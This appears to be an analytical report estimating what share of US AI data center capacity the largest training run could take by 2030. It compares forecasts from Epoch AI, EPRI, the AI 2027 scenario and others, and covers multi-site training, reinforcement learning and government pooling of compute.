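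| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,020,000 |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta (shared with Microsoft) | Microsoft | 770,000 |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Wisconsin (shared with Microsoft) | Microsoft | 450,000 |
| OpenAI | Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | 250,000 |
| OpenAI | Goodyear, Arizona (shared with Microsoft) | Microsoft | 210,000 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 820,000 |
| Anthropic | Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | 510,000 |
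| Anthropic | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | 280,000 |
| Anthropic | Lake Mariner, New York (shared with G42) | Fluidstack | 270,000 |
| Anthropic | Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon | 170,000 |

Excluding the Google chips and the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic also rents, its largest site has 40% of the capacity in the table and its three Amazon sites together have 73%, so linking one landlord's sites would help a great deal. Linking New Carlisle to Colossus 1 would require Amazon and SpaceX to cooperate on a private network for a shared customer, and there is no public sign that rival landlords have done this for a training run.

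Combining sites is also harder when they use different chips. Amazon's sites mostly use its own Trainium chips, Google's use TPUs, and Microsoft's mainly use Nvidia's. Data parallelism can in principle combine them, because each site can process a share of the batch that matches its speed. But the developer has to write and tune a version of the training program for each kind of chip, and small differences in how the chips round numbers can make errors hard to trace. Every site also has to wait for the slowest. If one of ten sites, with a tenth of the chips, takes 20% longer than planned to process its share, the whole run slows by up to 20%.

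Cloud companies have to keep some capacity available where their customers need it, because they sell computing by region and a business that keeps its records in Virginia may not accept chips in Oregon. A developer can pause its own experiments for a few months to make room for a run, but the chips this frees may be scattered among sites still serving customers. Ten sites with 50 MW free each are less useful for pre-training than one site with 500 MW free, even with good links between them.

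### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pre-training, because sites can produce attempts at tasks independently. Only the chips that update the model have to exchange gradients after every batch. The other sites occasionally need a new copy of the model, and they send back mostly text.

At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 16 trillion parameters takes up roughly 128 terabits. A link of one terabit a second could deliver a new copy in about two minutes, so hourly updates would occupy it less than 4% of the time. Sending back even a billion tokens a second, at 32 bits each, would take only 32 gigabits a second. Pre-training the same model would need hundreds of times more bandwidth.

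Mixed chips and rented sites matter less here too. An attempt from a TPU in one company's data center is as useful as one from an Nvidia chip in another's, and a slow site only delivers fewer attempts. The developer can usually still use results from a site whose copy of the model is slightly out of date.

The linked cluster could then be a small part of the run. If a fifth of the chips adjust the model and the rest produce attempts, a 1 GW cluster could support a run that draws 5 GW, with the other 4 GW at any sites that can run the model. These proportions are illustrative, and developers don't publish theirs.

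Using scattered sites for one run helps only during the reinforcement learning stage. Pre-training still has to fit on a single site or a group of well-linked ones, so a developer with scattered capacity could reach a much higher peak share of the country's capacity late in a run than at the start.

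## What share one run could take by 2030

Forecasts since 2025 imply that the largest training run of 2030 could use anywhere from about 2% to more than 30% of US AI capacity. Nobody forecasts that share directly. Some researchers project the run's power, some project how much computing the leading developers will have, and others estimate how a year's training compute is divided among models. Comparing their results requires a few conversions, and much of the disagreement comes from estimates of total US capacity rather than estimates of the run.

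### The power of the largest run

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They got there by estimating how fast the power of the largest run would grow:

*growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)*

The forecast was that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, its average since 2018, while chips would do 33% to 52% more work per watt each year and runs would get 10% to 20% longer each year. The lower efficiency figure averages two measured trends, 26% a year across 47 chips and 40% a year across nine of the most widely used AI chips. The higher figure adds a doubling of efficiency over five years from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. At the middle of each range, the power a run needs grows 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.6-fold a year. Drawing the three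 rates at random gave an 80% range of 2.2 to 2.9.

The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Runs had been getting 26% to 50% longer every year, and by 2025 many lasted about 100 days. Another six years at 26% would bring them to 400 days. Earlier research at Epoch AI had found that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Competition probably makes the practical maximum shorter. EPRI and Epoch AI therefore assumed that run length would grow more slowly, reaching about 200 days in 2030. Shorter runs need more chips at once, so power grows faster than its historical 2.2-fold a year. They noted that developers might instead accept slower growth in training compute, in which case the largest run would need about 4 GW.

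The estimate also depends on the starting point. The range of 4 to 16 GW is 80 MW, the level of EPRI and Epoch AI's fitted trend at the start of 2025, multiplied by 51 or 205. Starting from Grok 3's site of about 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI fitted the trend to the five largest models of each period because a single record run can be far larger than the others.

The forecast has held up so far. GPT-6 Astra's chips needed at least 210 MW, or about 250 MW with cooling and losses. The forecast growth rates imply 180 to 230 MW for the start of 2026 and 260 to 400 MW for the middle of the year. But Epoch AI did not model in detail whether developers could get several gigawatts for one run, and it doubted that the upper end of the forecast was feasible by 2030.

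### The country's capacity in 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI projected US AI capacity at several growth rates from their 2025 baseline of 5 GW and found that it could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030. The last two columns are calculated by division.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth a year | US AI capacity in 2030 | Share of a 4 GW run | Share of a 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for chip production | 70% | 70 GW | 6% | 23% |
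| Trend in installed Nvidia chips | 64% | 60 GW | 7% | 27% |
| Hyperscalers' investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 50 GW | 8% | 32% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's investment forecast | 5% | 30 GW | 13% | 53% |

If the country has 50 GW of AI data center capacity, one run would take 8% to 32% of it. The extreme combinations are unlikely, because a company can only build a 16 GW run if investors are still spending heavily on AI, and that spending would also raise the country's total. At the central growth rates, one run would use 9.5 GW of the country's 60 GW, or 16%.

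On the same trend lines, the largest run in 2025 uses 80 MW of the country's 5 GW, or 1.6%. The share rises tenfold in five years because the run's power grows 2.6-fold a year and the country's capacity only 1.64-fold. Another five years at those rates would take the run to 160% of capacity, so eventually the run's power has to grow more slowly or the country's capacity has to grow faster.

More recent estimates of the total are much higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which accompanies a scenario about European AI policy, puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and 370 GW by 2031, with a little under 70% of it in the United States. Growth averages about 65% a year, almost the same as the Nvidia trend in the table, so the estimate is higher because the starting total and the US fraction are both higher. The forecast projects that growth will slow to 25% a year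 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This implies about 300 GW worldwide in 2030, with about 200 GW in the United States.

A run of 4 to 16 GW would take 2% to 8% of 200 GW. The 30 GW figure for the start of 2026 is probably too high for chips in operation, since it matches Epoch AI's estimate for all chips sold by then, including those not yet installed. If the country did have 200 GW, developers could also more easily build a run larger than 16 GW. Still, run sizes have stayed on trend since 2025 while estimates of total capacity have risen, which lowers the share.

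### Shares in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean forecast computing speed instead of power. He expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, up from 5% to 10% in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic would rent more computing from Microsoft and Amazon. Google and Meta would move chips from their other businesses to their AI laboratories, raising the laboratories' share of each company's chips from about 30% to 90% at Google and 80% at Meta. Smaller American users' share of the world total would fall from 23% to 11%.

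Dean also expected training runs to take a falling part of the leader's computing, about 20% by the end of 2027. Multiplying the two gives 3% to 4% of world computing. If 70% of the world's capacity is in the United States and the run is entirely there, it takes 4% to 6% of the American total. Dean's named runs show how the two trends offset each other (the last column is their product):

| Run in the forecast | Period | Leader's share of world computing | Run's share of the leader's computing | Run's share of world computing |
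|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

In this scenario, the leading developer's share of world computing triples, but its training run never uses more than 5% of the world total. In 2027 the developer stops pre-training larger models and keeps improving the one it trained in 2026.

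Dean's forecast of fleet sizes in 2025 was close. He expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of the year, and Epoch AI later estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading developer to average 1 million H100e over the year. OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million, an average of 0.9 to 1.1 million depending on how steadily the chips arrived. He expected the leader to have 9% of the world total in the second half of the year, and OpenAI probably had a little more than that by December.

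He overestimated the size of the training runs. He forecast that the first would use 10^27 calculations and about 240,000 H100e, but the largest known run of that period, for Grok 3, used about 4 × 10^26 calculations on 100,000 H100s. He forecast that the second, starting in July 2025, would use about 650,000 H100e, but the largest cluster that OpenAI has since disclosed, Astra's, had at least 250,000. The 40% share he gave to training runs, which he had called a best guess, now looks like the weak part of the forecast.

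### The largest run's part of all training

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross the thresholds that governments use to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The forecast depends on how a year's training compute is divided among models, and in particular on the fraction used by the largest run, which Kumar and Manning call the largest model share.

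They calculated past shares from Epoch AI's database of notable models. GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute of all the models released in 2020, Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022, and GPT-4o took about 10% in 2024. Their figures for 2023 imply 37% for Gemini Ultra. They discarded the 78% for 2018 as an outlier. For 2025 to 2028, they drew values between 5% and 50%, weighted toward the lower end, with a midpoint of about 16%.

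The largest run's share matters to Kumar and Manning's forecast because developers can train more models with the same total compute if the largest run is smaller. Suppose developers use 10^30 calculations on training in a year. If the largest run takes half, about five typical models fit into each tenfold range of size. If it takes 5%, about 56 do. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 calculations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Extrapolating its own data, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, within Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026. That agreement is weak evidence about the largest run's share, since quite different shares can produce counts in the same range.

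Kumar and Manning assumed that training would take 30% of all AI computing in 2027 and 2028. If the largest run uses 16% of training computing, it uses 4.7% of the year's AI computing. With a range of 5% to 50%, it uses 1.5% to 15%. A run that lasts six months takes twice those shares while it is under way, or 3% to 30% of world AI computing, with a geometric midpoint of 9.5%. If the United States has 70% of that computing and hosts the whole run, the run takes 4% to 43% of the American total, with a midpoint of 14%.

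The 5% to 50% range comes from only six or seven yearly values. The database also leaves out unreleased models and models whose computing nobody has estimated, so the true shares of the largest runs were probably lower. Training's 30% share is uncertain too. Kumar and Manning also tried another Epoch AI model's allocation, which gave training 70% of computing in 2028, although that may include experiments. EPRI's paper cites a separate forecast that all training in 2030 will use about five times as much compute as the largest run, which implies that the largest run will use about 20% of training compute.

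The table below uses the conversions above to put the forecasts on one scale. The 2024 estimate is for the most one developer could assemble, while the others are closer to predictions of what developers will do.

| Forecast | Year | Range for one run, share of US AI capacity | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 2030 | 16% to 40% | 26% |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 50 GW in the US | 2030 | 8% to 32% | 16% (with 60 GW) |
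| The same runs, 200 GW in the US | 2030 | 2% to 8% | 5% |
| Kumar and Manning, six-month run | 2027 to 2028 | 4% to 43% | 14% |
| Dean | End of 2027 | 4% to 6% | 5% |

Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low values of the largest model share because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. Epoch AI has since argued that two companies are instead taking a growing share of the world's computing.

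### How much room the leaders have left

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. It then worked an example in which they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share after *t* years is

*20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t*

The share is 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. During the sixth year it would pass 100%, which is impossible.

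By then the two companies would be using nearly all the world's AI chips, so their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. For theirs to keep quadrupling every year, chip makers would have to quadruple the total every year too. Chips get about 30% more cost-effective a year, so most of that growth would have to come from spending. Epoch AI calculated that annual spending on AI data centers would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

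The timing depends heavily on how much faster the leaders' capacity grows than the world's total. If the leaders quadrupled their capacity each year while the total grew 2.2-fold, they could sustain that pace for less than three years. If their capacity grew only 10% a year relative to the total, their share would take about seven years to double. OpenAI plans to grow more slowly than fourfold a year. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would require 2.5-fold annual growth, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

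The leaders may also reach a limit well below 80%, because long contracts and the advertising systems at Google and Meta already take up much of the remaining capacity. Epoch AI notes that gaining more of the market could be very difficult and expensive. Demand may also be rising for cheaper models that anyone can download, which run on other companies' chips.

Progress would continue after reaching the limit, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving. Economic growth might speed up enough to pay for the expansion, though Epoch AI treats that as a transformation rather than something to plan on.

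The computing available for a single run depends as much on the number of leading companies as on their combined share. If two companies split 80% of the world's computing equally, each has 40%, but if five do, each has 16%, hardly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The slowdown would also reduce the share of a fleet that one run can use. Under the front-loading formula, training's share of the fleet falls from 80% to 67% if training compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold.

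### If a government pooled capacity

A government could combine several companies' fleets and so raise one run's share much faster than the market would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, describes growing calls for the US government to get involved in frontier AI research. These include a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

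Such a project could buy new chips or take over existing ones. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations, roughly two years ahead of the trend. That spending would match the Apollo program's 0.8% share of American economic output. The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4% at its peak, or about $122 billion a year today. Epoch AI calls the 100-day run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, although its figures give about 5,700. It would be about 60% as large as the run the trend implies for 2030.

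An Apollo-sized budget would add only a quarter to the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies were already spending on AI worldwide in 2026. Taking over chips that developers already run would concentrate more computing in one run. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers had 38%. If all those chips were in the United States, and the country had 70% of the world total, the two companies had 26% of American capacity and the five had 54%. A run that took half of the five companies' chips would use 27% of the country's capacity, about the same as the 2024 estimate for one company.

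Epoch AI's count of chip owners suggests that the number of companies involved would be manageable, since five own 71% of the world's AI computing. Getting them to work on one run would be much harder:

1. The government would need legal authority, or the companies' agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to let the president put defense orders ahead of others, but whether it would cover months of exclusive use of several companies' data centers is an open question. A voluntary pool would have to satisfy competition law.
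2. Somebody would have to compensate the owners, the developers and the customers who hold contracts for the capacity.
3. The companies would have to agree on one model design, and their engineers would have to solve the problems of mixed chips and scattered sites on a larger scale than any single developer faces.
4. Every site that held a copy of the model would need protection against theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and pooling would add more buildings and staff to check.

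The steps that need engineers would take months or years, and lawsuits could delay the others. Epoch AI thinks political will and heavy upfront spending could shorten construction times, but it found little evidence of how much.

In his scenario, Dean assumed that China would keep roughly 12% of the world's AI computing and unify it in a single national project, with 90% of Chinese computing going to the most advanced AI by the end of 2027. He offered this as a projection of what China might do. If 20% of the project's chips went into one run, the same fraction as for the leading American company, the run would use 18% of China's capacity, three to four times the American share on Dean's figures. But the whole project would have about 12 million H100e, fewer than the 15 to 20 million he projected for a single leading American company.

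The 12% may be too high. Europe 2031 puts China at about 11% of world AI capacity measured by power but only 5% measured by computing speed, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. A pooled Chinese run could therefore use a very large share of China's electricity for AI and still be smaller than the largest American run.

### Three cases for 2030

Combining the evidence on users' shares and peak shares does not require a forecast of the total. The results below are arithmetic on three sets of inputs, and no forecaster has published them. They leave out government pooling.

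In the low case, the leading developer has 15% of American capacity, the bottom of the range for OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. One run takes 10% of its fleet, which is within the 7% to 15% minimum for GPT-6 Astra. This would happen if competitors kept pace and the leader continued to use most of its computing for experiments and customers.

The middle case assumes that the leading developer has 18% of world computing, Dean's figure for late 2027. That is about 25% of the American total if 70% of the world's capacity is in the United States. It also assumes that the run uses 30% of the developer's fleet. GPT-4.5 used 20% to 50% of its developer's fleet, probably in the lower half of that range.

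In the high case, the leading developer holds 40% of the country's AI data center capacity, half of the 80% that two companies hold at the end of Epoch AI's example. Its training run uses 75% of that fleet, as Grok 3 did, which comes to 30% of the country's capacity. Both shares are possible together only if training compute is still tripling every year when the two leaders have used up most of their room to grow. If it only doubles, the run's peak share of the fleet falls to 67% and its share of the country's capacity to 27%. The developer would also have to stop nearly all its experiments during the run and link most of its sites.

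| Case | User's share of US capacity | Peak share of the fleet | Share of US capacity for one run | Power if the US has 50 GW | Power if the US has 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.75 GW | 3 GW |
| Middle | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 3.75 GW | 15 GW |
| High | 40% | 75% | 30% | 15 GW | 60 GW |
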